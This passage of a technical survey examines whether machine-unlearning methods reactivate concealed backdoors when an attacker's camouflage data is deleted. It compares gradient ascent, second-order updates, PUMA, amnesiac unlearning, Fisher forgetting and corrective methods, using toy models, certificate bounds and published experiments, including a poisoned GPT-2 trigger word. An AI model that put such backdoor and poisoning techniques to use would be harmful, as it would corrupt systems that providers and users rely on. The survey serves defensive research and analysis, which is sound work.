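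Theory offers little guidance on how to set the rate, τ. For certain convex losses, Warnecke and colleagues prove that the gradient norm remaining after a first-order update is at most (1 + τγn) × B, where n is the number of records, γ limits how fast the gradient can change, and B depends on the size of the requested correction. They conclude that τ should be small, but the bound is smallest at τ = 0, when the provider does nothing, so it cannot show how large a step the deletion requires.

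### Repeated gradient ascent

Plain gradient ascent takes the same kind of step many times. *Learn to Unlearn* (Qu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes it as training in reverse, with the provider maximising the loss on the deleted records. It also needs only the forget set.

This kind of ascent has no natural stopping point, whereas ordinary training usually slows down as it approaches a minimum. In the one-weight model with a rate of 0.025, successive steps move the weight to 0.2, 0.44, 0.73 and 1.07. The steps get longer because the slope of the camouflage loss increases with w, so the weight passes 0.8 without slowing. A provider can limit the number of steps, but the limit is another setting to guess. The provider can also alternate the steps with ordinary training on the retained data, which would pull the weight back towards 0.8, but the method was meant to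 work without that data.

Ascent can also make the model less accurate on records that resemble the deleted ones, a risk that Qu and colleagues note for retained data. Camouflage images with correct labels look much like ordinary images of the same class, so raising the loss on the camouflage images can teach the model to misclassify the ordinary ones.

### The second-order update

Warnecke and colleagues remove the need for a rate by dividing by the curvature. Their second-order update is

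−H⁻¹ × (Σ∇ℓ(z̃) − Σ∇ℓ(z)),

where H is the Hessian of the original training loss, with the forget set still included. This resembles the Newton step of Guo and colleagues, who used the Hessian of the retained data. In the one-weight model, using the full data's curvature instead stops the update at 0.44, a little over half of the way to the retrained value.

When the forget set is a tiny part of the training data, the two Hessians are usually almost the same. A concealed backdoor is an exception. Camouflage records may make up under 1% of the training data but a large share of the records that carry the trigger, so deleting them can greatly change the curvature in the direction that controls the backdoor.

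The provider needs the training data, or a sample of it, to estimate the Hessian. For a linear model with about 2,000 weights, the provider can calculate the whole matrix in advance and store it. For larger models, Warnecke and colleagues approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient without building the matrix. On the *Alice in Wonderland* model, this took less than 30 seconds and was 28 times as fast as retraining. The approximation introduces its own error. The formula also assumes a convex loss, as do the proofs for the Newton step.

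### PUMA

In *PUMA*, Wu, Hashemi and Srinivasa (2022) aim instead for the model to perform as well after the deletion as before it, even where retraining would not achieve this. They reason that a model retrained after many deletions may have too little data left to learn from.

PUMA first estimates how each record has influenced the weights, by multiplying the record's gradient by the inverse Hessian. Write φ for the result. Next it estimates how much each φ affects a measure of performance that the provider has chosen. It then looks for a small adjustment λ to the importance of each retained record, so that together the adjustments cancel the effect of the deletion on performance. Finally, it changes the weights by

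η × (Σφ over the forget set − Σλφ over the retained data).

The number η, which Wu and colleagues call the projection rate, serves as an unlearning rate and has to be much smaller than 1. Their derivation assumes that the importance of each record changes only slightly, whereas a deletion reduces it from 1 to 0. A small η keeps the assumption reasonable, but PUMA then removes only the fraction η of each deleted record's estimated influence.

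In the one-weight model, φ for the camouflage adds up to the same 0.44. If the provider measures performance on ordinary records, which the weight does not affect, PUMA has nothing to compensate for and the weight moves to 0.44η. If the provider knew the trigger and included triggered images with their true labels in the measure, PUMA would adjust the retained records to cancel nearly all of this movement. Preserving performance therefore protects against the backdoor only if the performance measure includes triggered images.

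With η = 0.025, the one-weight model would move only to 0.011. A network can move much further, because dividing by the curvature gives very large steps in directions where the loss is almost flat. This may explain why Zhao and colleagues, who also used 0.025 for PUMA, saw clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fall from 93.38% to 80.77%, even though the method is meant to leave performance unchanged. In their own tests, Huang and colleagues put the safe limit for η in PUMA at about 0.03. They also class PUMA as needing full access to the training data, since the Hessian and the adjustments both come from retained records.

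### Amnesiac unlearning by relabelling or subtraction

Di and colleagues tried only one approximate method, amnesiac unlearning, which comes from *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020). That paper proposes two quite different methods, and a result for one is little evidence about the other. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested either method.

One method, which Graves and colleagues call "unlearning", gives the records to be deleted randomly chosen wrong labels and briefly continues training on the modified dataset. It requires the retained data and, for a short time, a copy of the records to be deleted. Graves and colleagues argue that the month the GDPR allows for a deletion is long enough for this.

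Relabelling can turn camouflage points into poison. The one-weight model has only two labels, so the wrong label for a camouflage point is the attacker's. Training to minimum loss would then give w = 16/18 ≈ 0.89, which is higher than retraining gives. With ten classes, about one in nine of the wrong labels would be the attacker's. The rest would teach the model to associate the trigger with other classes, so the overall effect on the backdoor is hard to predict.

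The other method, which Graves and colleagues call amnesiac unlearning, reverses steps of the original training. The provider records which examples were in each batch and how each batch changed the weights. To delete a record, the provider subtracts the changes made by every batch that contained it. The method needs no retained data, but the provider has to store a set of changes as large as the model for every batch. For a network with 11 million weights, trained for 120 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, that is about 2 terabytes.

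The result differs from retraining because each change depends on the weights at the time. Suppose the one-weight model, without its penalty, learns from a batch of the four camouflage points and then from a batch of the four poison points, at a learning rate of 0.05. The camouflage moves w from 0 to −0.4, and the poison then moves it to 0.16. Subtracting the camouflage step gives 0.56, but training on the poison alone would have given 0.4. The camouflage made the poison step larger by lowering the weight from which it started.

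The error grows with further training. In every pass, the camouflage lowers the weight and the poison raises it again. After ten passes, removing all the decreases leaves a weight of about 5.1, while ten passes on poison alone would give about 1. Batches in a real network mix ordinary, poison and camouflage records, so the effect would be less clear-cut.

Another difficulty is that undoing a batch also undoes what the model learned from the other records in it. Graves and colleagues recommend the method for small deletions, ideally of one person's record, and say that larger deletions need some further training to restore performance. If the 300 or so camouflage images of Di and colleagues were scattered at random over CIFAR-10, they would be in about 54% of the batches in every pass, and the provider would have to reverse more than half of the training.

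### LIRF

*Learning with Recoverable Forgetting* (2022) introduced LIRF, a method for providers who may want the deleted knowledge back. It moves what the network learned from the deleted records into a separate deposit module, leaving a target network that handles the remaining data. The provider can later combine the two to recover the original abilities.

According to Huang and colleagues, LIRF trains the target network on the forget set with random labels and uses a distillation loss to carry over selected behaviour from the original network. LIRF does not need the retained data, but the random labels raise the same problem with camouflage as in relabelling. LIRF's deposit module also keeps what the provider was supposed to delete. A provider who discovered an attack could use the module to reverse the deletion, but someone who had asked for erasure under privacy law might reasonably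 object to it.

### Fisher forgetting

Adding random noise to a model's trained weights can hide deleted records, though without a certificate. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) proposed a scrubbing method of this kind, now known as Fisher forgetting. It adds more noise to weights that matter less for the retained data, as measured by the Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. The paper proves that scrubbing is optimal for a quadratic loss and gives an upper bound on how much information about the forget set remains.

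It also presents the method as requiring no access to the original training data. But the method uses Fisher information, which a provider who intends to discard the data would have to calculate beforehand.

*Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020) compared Fisher forgetting with a newer method and found that Fisher forgetting made many more errors on retained and test data for the same degree of forgetting. More noise removed more information but also raised the test error. Noise also has no preferred direction, so it can activate a concealed backdoor. In the one-weight model, noise around w = 0 is as likely to raise the weight as to lower it. About 16% of the time, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would raise the weight above 0.5, which is enough to activate the backdoor on the image in the earlier example.

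### Measuring closeness to retraining

Because these methods have no certificate, researchers judge them by experiment. A simple measure is accuracy on the forget set, which should match the accuracy of a model retrained without that data and can therefore remain high. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports a test in which the deleted images showed babies. The retrained model still classified about 93% of them correctly, presumably because similar images remained in the training data. Amnesiac unlearning reduced the figure to under 1%, so it removed far more than the influence of the deleted images.

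When camouflage images carry the trigger, a correctly unlearned model may have close to zero accuracy on them. The retrained road-sign model of Alam and colleagues gave the attacker's label to nearly all triggered images, and would probably do the same to the deleted camouflage. Low accuracy on the camouflage could therefore mean either that an update matched retraining or that it damaged the model's ability to classify those images.

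Another common measure is membership inference, which uses an attack to guess whether a given record was in the training data. Researchers often take a lower success rate as a sign of better unlearning. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) points out that retraining does not always get the lowest score, even though it removes the data completely. The attacks make mistakes, and their scores also depend on the choice of attack and test records. In the experiment with baby images, the membership score was about 77 for the retrained model and about 1 for amnesiac unlearning, so ranking by lowest score would have wrongly put amnesiac unlearning ahead of retraining.

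A score can also be suspiciously low. If a model treats deleted records differently from other records it has not seen, an outsider can use that difference to identify them. *Forgetting Outside the Box* calls this the Streisand effect and warns that Fisher forgetting may cause it. The paper also measures relearn time, or how long the model takes to learn the deleted records again. Fast relearning suggests that the weights still contain information about them. Ordinary training on the retained data did poorly by these measures because it left the information in the weights.

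Tu and colleagues propose a score on which retraining is always perfect. They randomly divide a dataset into retained records, a forget set and an equally large test set that the model never sees. An adversary receives the unlearned model and a stream of records from either the forget set or the test set, and has to say which. The adversary's advantage is

| P(says "test" when the records are from the forget set) − P(says "test" when they are from the test set) |,

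where each probability is an average over all possible divisions of the data. Suppose an adversary always takes blurry images for deleted ones. On a single division this could look like skill, but over all divisions each image is in the forget set as often as in the test set, and the bias cancels out. The best possible adversary has zero advantage against retraining. Calculating the score exactly is too expensive, so Tu and colleagues also provide an approximation, the SWAP test.

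Zero advantage is necessary but not sufficient for a close match with retraining. An untrained network with random weights would also score perfectly, because it contains no information about any record, though its clean accuracy would reveal the problem. The score also averages over random forget sets, whereas an attacker chooses records that work together, so a method could do well on average and still handle camouflage badly.

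Researchers can instead compare the updated model directly with a retrained one. The distance between their weights is an unreliable measure, as Tu and colleagues note, because even two retrained models can be far apart. Comparing outputs avoids this problem, but the result depends on the inputs chosen. In the one-weight model, weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.6 give identical outputs on ordinary test data, so all three models would appear to match retraining, although only one does.

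## The view that faithful unlearning brings the backdoor back

Di et al. and Alam et al. expected their attacks to work against approximate unlearning because it aims to match retraining, which brings the backdoor back. If they are right, a method that matches retraining more closely should bring the backdoor back more reliably. For certified methods, one can use ε and δ to calculate a minimum probability that the backdoor returns.

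### Evidence from retraining

The argument holds only if the attack works when the provider retrains. Alam and colleagues tested this with four kinds of trigger on each of four image datasets, using SISA to delete the camouflage. The table gives the attack success rate for each dataset, averaged over the four triggers.

| Dataset | Poison alone | With camouflage | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
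| CIFAR-10 | 99.06% | 17.89% | 99.31% |
| Road signs | 97.56% | 6.62% | 96.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.65% | 9.24% | 93.75% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.96% | 11.57% | 95.23% |

Deleting the camouflage brought every average back to within two percentage points of its level with poison alone.

*UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a controller on recorded episodes of behaviour and their rewards. The poison episodes reward bad actions when the trigger is present, and the camouflage episodes reward good actions equally. With one training algorithm on a simulated hopping robot, the trigger initially lowered the controller's reward by 173 points out of about 3,650. After the provider deleted the camouflage and retrained, the trigger lowered the reward by 934 points. Deleting the same number of ordinary episodes instead led to a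 reduction of 244. The comparison is rough because the control was a separately trained model, but the difference is too large to attribute to having less data.

The cost rose in all six combinations of robot and algorithm that Wang and colleagues tested. In one of them, the camouflage had not hidden the backdoor well, and the cost rose only from 936 to 1,110.

### What a certificate implies

Let B be the event that a model has an active backdoor. The provider could define this as an attack success rate of at least 90% on a fixed set of triggered images. Let R be the probability of B after retraining and U the probability of B after unlearning. (The earlier definition of a certificate used U for the unlearning method itself.) Having an active backdoor is a property of a model, so B can take the place of T in that definition. One of the two inequalities then becomes

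R ≤ e^ε × U + δ, so U ≥ e^(−ε) × (R − δ).

The other inequality, applied to models without an active backdoor, becomes

1 − U ≤ e^ε × (1 − R) + δ, so U ≥ 1 − e^ε × (1 − R) − δ.

Both lower bounds hold, so U is at least the larger of the two. The second is usually larger when the attack is reliable. Suppose retraining restores the backdoor 98% of the time, leaving 2% of retrained models without it. A certificate with ε = 1 then allows unlearning to produce models without the backdoor at most about 2.7 times as often, or 5.4% of the time.

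The second result also holds under a weaker certificate. It needs only the inequality that limits how much more often unlearning can produce a given kind of model, so a one-sided certificate such as the one in *Beyond Uniform Deletion* is enough.

The next table shows this calculation for R = 0.98 and δ = 0.00001. The calculation assumes that the certificate covers the whole forget set, although many certificates weaken as deletions accumulate. The last column gives a maximum for U, found by applying the first inequality to models without an active backdoor.

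| ε | First minimum for U | Second minimum for U | Maximum for U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.887 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 0.361 | 0.946 | 0.993 |
| 4 | 0.018 | below zero | 0.9996 |

At ε = 0.1, unlearning restores the backdoor almost exactly as often as retraining does. At ε = 1, it restores the backdoor at least 94.6% of the time. One of the two lower bounds on this rate reaches zero at ε of about 3.9, so at ε = 4 only the other remains, at 1.8%.

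If a provider unlearns with ε = 4, an attacker can no longer count on the deletion to activate the backdoor. But the provider is no safer, because the certificate allows the backdoor to return as often as it would after retraining, or slightly more often. The attacker may also be able to estimate the chance of its return by experiment, since the attack that Zhao and colleagues describe involves training stand-in models that imitate both the provider's training and its unlearning.

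Choosing a weak certificate is a poor defence for another reason, which is that ε and δ also protect the people who delete their data. Tu and colleagues define unlearning quality as 1 minus the best adversary's advantage, so a perfect method scores 1. They prove that a certified method scores at least

(4 − 4δ)/(e^ε + 1) − 1.

This is 0.90 at ε = 0.1 and 0.08 at ε = 1. At ε = 4 it is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

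The minimum for U also depends on how well the attack works under retraining. If R were 0.8 instead of 0.98, the minimum at ε = 1 would fall from 0.946 to 0.456.

### The backdoor as a test

The same bounds follow from limits on how well an outsider could tell unlearned models from retrained ones. Suppose someone tries the trigger on a model and guesses "retrained" if the backdoor is active and "unlearned" if it is not. If unlearning usually left the backdoor inactive, these guesses would usually be right, but a strict certificate rules out any test that accurate.

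*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) gives the general limit on such tests. If a test mistakes a share α of retrained models for unlearned ones, it must mistake at least

max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε × α, e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − α)}

of the unlearned models for retrained ones. In the backdoor test, α is 1 − R and the share of mistaken unlearned models is U. Substituting these gives the two minimums above. The formula is equivalent to the certificate, so no higher minimum follows from ε and δ alone. According to *Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests* (2021), Wasserman and Zhou (2010) and Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2017) showed how to express differential privacy, which uses the same inequalities, as a limit on tests.

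### Training runs and triggered inputs

A published attack success rate cannot simply stand in for R, because R and U are shares of training runs, whereas the attack success rate is a share of the inputs to one model. If the average attack success rate is 98%, every model might misclassify 98% of triggered images, so that all of them pass the 90% threshold and R is 1. Or 98% of the models might misclassify every triggered image and the rest none, so that R is 0.98.

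Alam and colleagues averaged their results over five runs, which is too few to estimate R precisely. Even if the backdoor were active in all five, R could plausibly be as low as 0.55, because that result would still occur about 5% of the time. Confirming by the same standard that R is at least 0.98 would take 149 retrainings, with the backdoor active in every one.

Di and colleagues attacked one chosen image at a time, so B is the event that the model gives that image the attacker's label. Their success rates are the shares of attacks that worked, where each attack had a different target image and different poison. With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, the poison worked in four attacks out of five. Some attacks might work in nearly every retraining and others in hardly any, so the 80% figure does not tell us how often a particular attack would work. Di and colleagues point out that an attacker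 can try several versions in private and use one that works. With a 20% success rate, ten attempts would give a roughly 90% chance of finding one. R for the data the attacker submits could then be well above the published average.

The bounds do apply to the attack success rate when it is averaged over runs as well as inputs. For each triggered image, let B be the event that the model gives that image the attacker's label. Each image then has its own R and U, and because the bounds are linear, they also hold for the averages. In Alam and colleagues' road-sign experiment, the average attack success rate after exact unlearning was 99.49%. If certified training gave the same average after retraining, the average after certified unlearning would be at least 98.6% at ε = 1 and 72% at ε = 4. However, the experiment used ordinary training, and the noise in certified training could weaken the backdoor.

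### Deleted data and retained data

Guo and colleagues designed their certificate to stop an adversary from extracting information about deleted records. In a concealed attack, those records are the attacker's own camouflage, so the certificate protects the attacker's privacy. It does not guarantee that the retained records are safe to train on. A retrained model with an active backdoor would get a perfect score on Tu and colleagues' evaluation, because the model contains no trace of the camouflage.

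A certificate keeps the result of unlearning close to that of retraining, so it can also help the provider when retraining would usually remove the backdoor. Guo and colleagues mention data poisoning as one reason to remove records from a model. Suppose the provider finds the poison and deletes it along with the camouflage, and the backdoor would then survive only 1% of retrainings. With ε = 1, it would survive certified unlearning at most 2.7% of the time.

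Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, treat removing harmful data as a separate problem from privacy. They assume that a provider has found only some of the manipulated records. Retraining without those records is then no longer the standard to aim for, because the model still learns the harmful behaviour from the rest. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) takes the same position.

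Goel and colleagues found in experiments that manipulating 1% of the training data caused harm that retraining could not remove, even after the provider had deleted 80% of the manipulated records. On CIFAR-10, that would leave 100 of 500 poison images. The same pattern appears in the one-weight model. With the camouflage gone and p poison points left, retraining gives a weight of p/(p + 1), so deleting three of the four poison points lowers the weight only from 0.8 to 0.5.

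Selective Synaptic Dampening, an approximate method, shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the other data. It did better than retraining, removing a backdoor when the provider had identified only 10% of the poison, though it also significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary images. A provider who knows about only some of the poison may therefore do better with a method that departs from retraining. However, Selective Synaptic Dampening failed completely on a different manipulation, in which half the images in each of two classes had the other class's label.

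A provider facing a concealed backdoor has less information than Goel and colleagues assume. They assume that the known records are a random sample of the manipulated ones and so show what the manipulation looks like. But the attacker's deletion request contains only camouflage, and the provider has no reason to think that anything is wrong. Goel and colleagues warn that even with a sample of the poison, finding the rest may be impossible if the sample is small and the manipulation is subtle.

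### Whether unlearning is at fault

An unlearning method can activate a backdoor without being faulty. Retraining without the camouflage removes its influence completely, and this also activates the backdoor. If the attacker had never submitted the camouflage, ordinary training would have produced a model with an active backdoor. Correctly deleting the camouflage produces that same model, because the poison that the provider mistakenly accepted is still in the training data.

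Unless it accidentally damages the model, an update can leave the backdoor inactive only by keeping some of the camouflage's influence or removing some of the poison's. In the one-weight model, the weight is 0 if the provider ignores the request, or if it deletes both the camouflage and the poison and then retrains. Ignoring the request breaks the promise to delete, while deleting the poison goes beyond the request and requires the provider to know which records are poisoned.

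Retraining can also activate the backdoor without a deletion request. Di and colleagues describe the threat as arising wherever an attacker can cause retraining, with unlearning as one example. A provider who happened to discard the camouflage while cleaning the dataset, and then retrained, would also activate the backdoor.

Methods without a certificate have no proven ε for the inequalities, so the argument depends on how closely they match retraining in practice. Wang and colleagues tested one such method, TrajDeleter, in three of their six combinations. The trigger's effect, measured as the percentage of reward lost, rose after unlearning, and the rise was 69% to 91% of the rise after retraining. They suggest that TrajDeleter left some of the camouflage's influence in place, and they do not claim that every approximate method would reactivate the backdoor.

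## The view that practical methods are too imprecise

A method without a certificate may leave much of the forget set's influence in the model. If that influence comes from camouflage, the backdoor could stay inactive even after the provider processes the deletion request. The main evidence for this view comes from experiments in which researchers deleted poison, not camouflage, so applying the results to concealed backdoors is an inference.

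### Deleting poison without removing its effect

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) trained models on poisoned data, then gave each unlearning method all the poison samples as the forget set. Retraining without those samples would remove the poison's effect completely, so any effect that remained was a failure of the method. Di and two of the other researchers had also worked on *Hidden Poison*, which introduced the concealed attack.

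The experiments used four kinds of poison. Targeted poison makes an image classifier mislabel one chosen picture. Backdoor poison makes a language model misjudge film reviews that contain the word "Disney". Indiscriminate poison lowers accuracy overall. Gaussian poison is random noise added to training records, which hardly affects predictions but leaves a measurable trace in the model.

The image classifier was a ResNet-18 trained for 100 passes over CIFAR-10, and the language model was GPT-2, with 355 million weights, fine-tuned for 10 passes over 25,000 film reviews. Each unlearning method could use up to 10% as much computation as the original training, a limit that Pawelczyk and colleagues considered generous.

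The eight methods included gradient descent on the retained data (with and without added noise), gradient ascent on the forget set, and Selective Synaptic Dampening. NegGrad+ combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retained data. CFk continues training only the last few layers, while EUk retrains those layers from scratch. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to imitate the original on retained data and differ from it on the forget set.

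To test for Gaussian poison, the researchers recorded the noise in each image. After unlearning, they checked whether that noise still correlated with the gradient of the model's loss at the clean version of the image. They set a threshold that flags 1% of noise patterns not used in training. Retraining does not use the deleted patterns either, so the test should flag 1% of those too for a retrained model. The table gives results for six of the methods, with 750 poisoned images as the forget set.

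| CIFAR-10 model | Deleted noise patterns flagged | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.0% | 89.9% |
| Gradient descent | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| CFk | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| EUk | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 1.5% | 87.3% |

The test flagged 2.8% before any unlearning, so gradient descent made no improvement by this measure. Noisy gradient descent removed most of the excess with a moderate loss of accuracy, but it did worse on GPT-2. When 2.5% of the reviews contained noise, it reduced the trace but left accuracy at 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining.

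A trace that raises the detection rate from 1% to 2.8% is faint, and it matters more for privacy than for a backdoor. The other poisons are closer to camouflage because they change what the model does. Gradient descent, CFk and EUk removed little or none of the targeted poison from the image classifier. Gradient ascent removed some of it, but accuracy fell by well over 10%. For indiscriminate poison, gradient descent undid part of the damage, while CFk and EUk made it worse. After the "Disney" attack, EUk left GPT-2 with an accuracy of zero, which is little evidence of whether the trigger word still had its effect.

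No method removed every kind of poison. The targeted attack succeeded on only about 30% of the chosen images, so the evidence on targeted poison comes from those images alone. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", still cites the overall finding as evidence that existing methods often fail to remove behaviour learned from poison.

### Why camouflage may be easier to remove

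Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. One is that poison moves a model further than the same number of ordinary records. In a linear regression experiment, they needed 3,200 ordinary records to match the shift caused by 1,000 poison records. The other is that poison moves the model in a direction that ordinary data does not affect. In the same experiment, the gradients of the clean records were almost at right angles to the change needed to undo the poison, so further training on those records could not produce that change.

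The second reason may not apply when the forget set is camouflage, because the retained data still includes the poison. In the one-weight model, suppose a provider trains on the four poison points without camouflage, which gives w = 0.8, and then deletes them. Only the penalty w² still acts on the weight. With an unlearning rate of 0.05, each step of gradient descent reduces w by a tenth, so four steps lower it to about 0.52, a third of the way to the retrained value of 0. If the provider instead deletes camouflage, four steps at the same rate raise w from 0 to 0.75, which is 94% of the way to the retrained value of 0.8, because the remaining poison pushes the weight up at every step.

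A method that trains on the retained data could therefore fail to remove a backdoor but still restore one. Plain gradient ascent lacks this advantage because it uses only the forget set.

The advantage may be smaller in a large network than in the one-weight model, however. A single weight cannot fit poison and camouflage at once, but a large network may be able to memorise both. If the network already gives every poison image the attacker's label, its loss on those images is close to zero and their gradients are small. A few more passes over the retained data might then barely change the model.

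### Updates that leave the model almost unchanged

Later experiments with ordinary images found such small changes. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, deleted half the images of one CIFAR-10 class. A retrained model misclassified 9.47% of the deleted images. After gradient descent or CFk, the model misclassified none of them, just as before the deletion. EUk raised the error only to 1.12%. Gradient ascent and Selective Synaptic Dampening raised it far above the retrained model's, to 61% and 66%.

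Noisy gradient descent came close to retraining on this measure, at 10.67%. But after noisy gradient descent, a membership inference attack failed on only 3.7% of the deleted images, compared with 22.5% after retraining.

*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of about 20 unlearning methods, includes the first-order and second-order updates of Warnecke and colleagues. A model retrained without 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images classified 90.1% of them correctly. The original model classified 100% of them correctly, as did the model after the second-order update, and the model after the first-order update classified 99.8% correctly. When the deleted data was a whole class of 5,000 images, retraining reduced accuracy on that class to zero and the first-order update reduced it to 5.6%, but the second-order update left it at 100%.

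The second-order update, with the settings used in *MUBox*, evidently did almost nothing. An equally weak update would leave a concealed backdoor inactive. The first-order result is harder to apply to camouflage. The first-order update had little effect on scattered images but a large effect on images that shared a label, perhaps because their gradients pointed in similar directions and added up. Camouflage images share the trigger but usually have different labels, so they fall somewhere between the two cases.

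### Residual knowledge

Hsu and colleagues also tested models on slightly altered copies of deleted images. For a deleted image with true label y, let x′ be a copy with a small random change. They define the image's residual knowledge as

r = P[unlearned model labels x′ as y] / P[retrained model labels x′ as y].

A value above 1 means the unlearned model recognises the altered copies more often than a retrained one does. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the deleted images had residual knowledge when the changes were too small to notice.

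Camouflage trains a model to give triggered images their true labels. If the deleted images were camouflage, a model that recognised altered copies of them would still be doing this, so some of the backdoor's suppression would have survived the deletion. But the experiment tested only images very similar to the deleted ones. An attacker would put the trigger on new pictures, which may look nothing like the camouflage, and the model could fail on those while still recognising copies of the deleted images.

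Hsu and colleagues also prove that certified unlearning cannot rule out disagreement with retraining on altered inputs. Their theorem guarantees only a small probability of disagreement at ordinary settings, at most about 0.003% when ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The earlier limits on how often a backdoor returns still hold, because they apply to any test that the provider or attacker fixes in advance, including one with altered images.

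RURK, a method proposed to reduce residual knowledge, trains on the retained data while raising the loss on altered copies of the deleted images. On CIFAR-10, its results on four measures differed from those of retraining by an average of 2.65 percentage points, compared with 2.71 for NegGrad+ and 8.22 for gradient descent. If RURK were used to remove camouflage, it would train the model to stop giving triggered images their true labels. Because the retained data would still contain the poison, the attacker's label would be a likely replacement. Reducing residual knowledge could therefore make the backdoor more likely to return.

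### Methods designed to remove poison

Goel and colleagues, in their work on corrective unlearning, found that Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a backdoor even when the provider had identified only some of the poisoned samples. Pawelczyk and colleagues could not find settings at which it removed their poisons, even when all the poisoned samples were identified. They attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial.

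Newer methods have done better against triggers. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) introduced a version of Selective Synaptic Dampening that modifies more and more weights until accuracy on the forget set drops below a chosen threshold. This version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) compares Potion with ordinary fine-tuning and with a new method, CUTS, which estimates how the corrupted records changed the weights and subtracts that change. In six tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 100%. CUTS reduced it to 2.3% or less in every test, but lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 18 percentage points. Potion reduced attack success to 2.3% with almost no loss of accuracy when 2% of the CIFAR-10 data was corrupted, but it left clean accuracy at 18.2% when 10% was corrupted.

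These results make it hard to argue that approximate methods are always too imprecise to change how a model responds to a trigger. But these methods remove a backdoor, whereas correctly deleting camouflage would restore one. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) cites a finding that methods designed to erase knowledge may fail to restore what a model knew before its data was corrupted. A camouflaged backdoor could be hard to restore for a similar reason.

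Selective Synaptic Dampening, for example, multiplies selected weights by a factor of at most 1. In the one-weight model, the weight is 0 before the deletion and would stay 0, so the backdoor would not return. The result could be different in a network that stored the effects of poison and camouflage separately. If poison had produced a weight of 0.8 and camouflage one of −0.8, shrinking only the second to zero would fully restore the backdoor. The published tests don't show which case is closer to a real network with camouflage.

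### How much camouflage has to go

The attacker does not need the provider to remove all of the camouflage's influence. Alam and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models from scratch with different amounts of camouflage and measured the attack success rate for four types of trigger.

| Trigger | No camouflage | One camouflage sample per poison sample | Five per poison sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard pattern (BadNets) | 100% | 63.4% | 17.7% |
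| Reduced colour detail (BppAttack) | 98.7% | 51.8% | 17.3% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 97.7% | 53.3% | 18.7% |
| Altered frequencies (FTrojan) | 99.9% | 52.0% | 17.9% |

Reducing the camouflage from five samples per poison sample to one removes 80% of it. For the checkerboard trigger, this raises the attack success rate from 17.7% to 63.4%, or 56% of the way back to 100%. For the other three triggers, it restores between 42% and 44% of the lost success. An update that left a fifth of the camouflage's influence in place might therefore still give the attacker a backdoor that works about half the time. That could be enough if the attacker can try several triggered images and needs only one to succeed.

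The one-weight model shows how a backdoor can work on some images and not others. At w = 0.3, the trigger changes the label of an image whose other features contribute −0.2, but not one whose other features contribute −0.5. As w rises, the trigger outweighs the other features in more images.

The same figures suggest that a weak update would achieve little. The last fifth of the camouflage accounts for roughly half of the suppression, so an update has to remove most of the camouflage's influence before the attack becomes reliable. Similarly, in the one-weight model, retraining after deleting one of the four camouflage points gives only 16% of the full effect, and deleting three gives 63%. An update as weak as the second-order one in *MUBox* would probably leave the attack success rate near 17.7%.

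Training with less camouflage is only a stand-in for partial unlearning. Alam and colleagues trained each model to completion on a smaller set of camouflage samples, so each sample in that set had its full influence. An approximate update starts from a model trained on the whole set and may weaken every sample's influence by different amounts. It may also disturb what the model learned from the poison. Gradient ascent, for example, could remove most of the suppression but also damage the model's ability to recognise the trigger, so the attack success rate could stay low.

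Alam et al. used only exact unlearning to delete camouflage, so their results do not show how much of the backdoor an approximate update would restore. Huang et al. and Zhao et al. measured this directly for PUMA and first-order updates.

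## The view that approximate updates create attacks of their own

Retraining uses only the retained data, so a deletion request can affect the new model only by removing records. Most approximate methods instead use the records in the request to calculate a change to the current model. The person making the request therefore supplies some of the input to that calculation, which gives an attacker options that retraining would not.

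Suppose a provider trains the one-weight model only on ordinary records, so w = 0. Someone then asks the provider to delete four correctly labeled images that carry the trigger but were never in the training data. Retraining leaves w at 0 because there is nothing to remove. A first-order update, however, raises the loss on whatever images it receives. With an unlearning rate of 0.1, it moves the weight to 0.8, the value that retraining gives after a concealed attack. If the trigger in the submitted images were twice as strong, the weight would reach 1.6.

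Published experiments have mostly used false records to ruin a model's accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. The attacks that activate a backdoor use genuine records, and it is less clear that all of them depend on approximation.

### Requests that remove too much

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, call this kind of harm over-unlearning. They consider a company that runs a model as an online service and has test data but no training data, so it relies on the records that users upload with their unlearning requests. A malicious user alters the records before uploading them. Over-unlearning occurs if the model then becomes less accurate than it would have been with the true records. In one example, a classifier recognises 90% of dogs. Unlearning a tenth of the dog images lowers this to 88%, but unlearning altered versions of the same images lowers it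 to 80%.

One kind of alteration adds a faint image from another class, so that the update also removes some of what the model has learned about that class. Another moves an image closer to the boundary between two classes, where the model is uncertain. A first-order update changes the weights very little when the model classifies an image confidently, because the gradient is small, but the gradient and the resulting change are larger when the model is uncertain.

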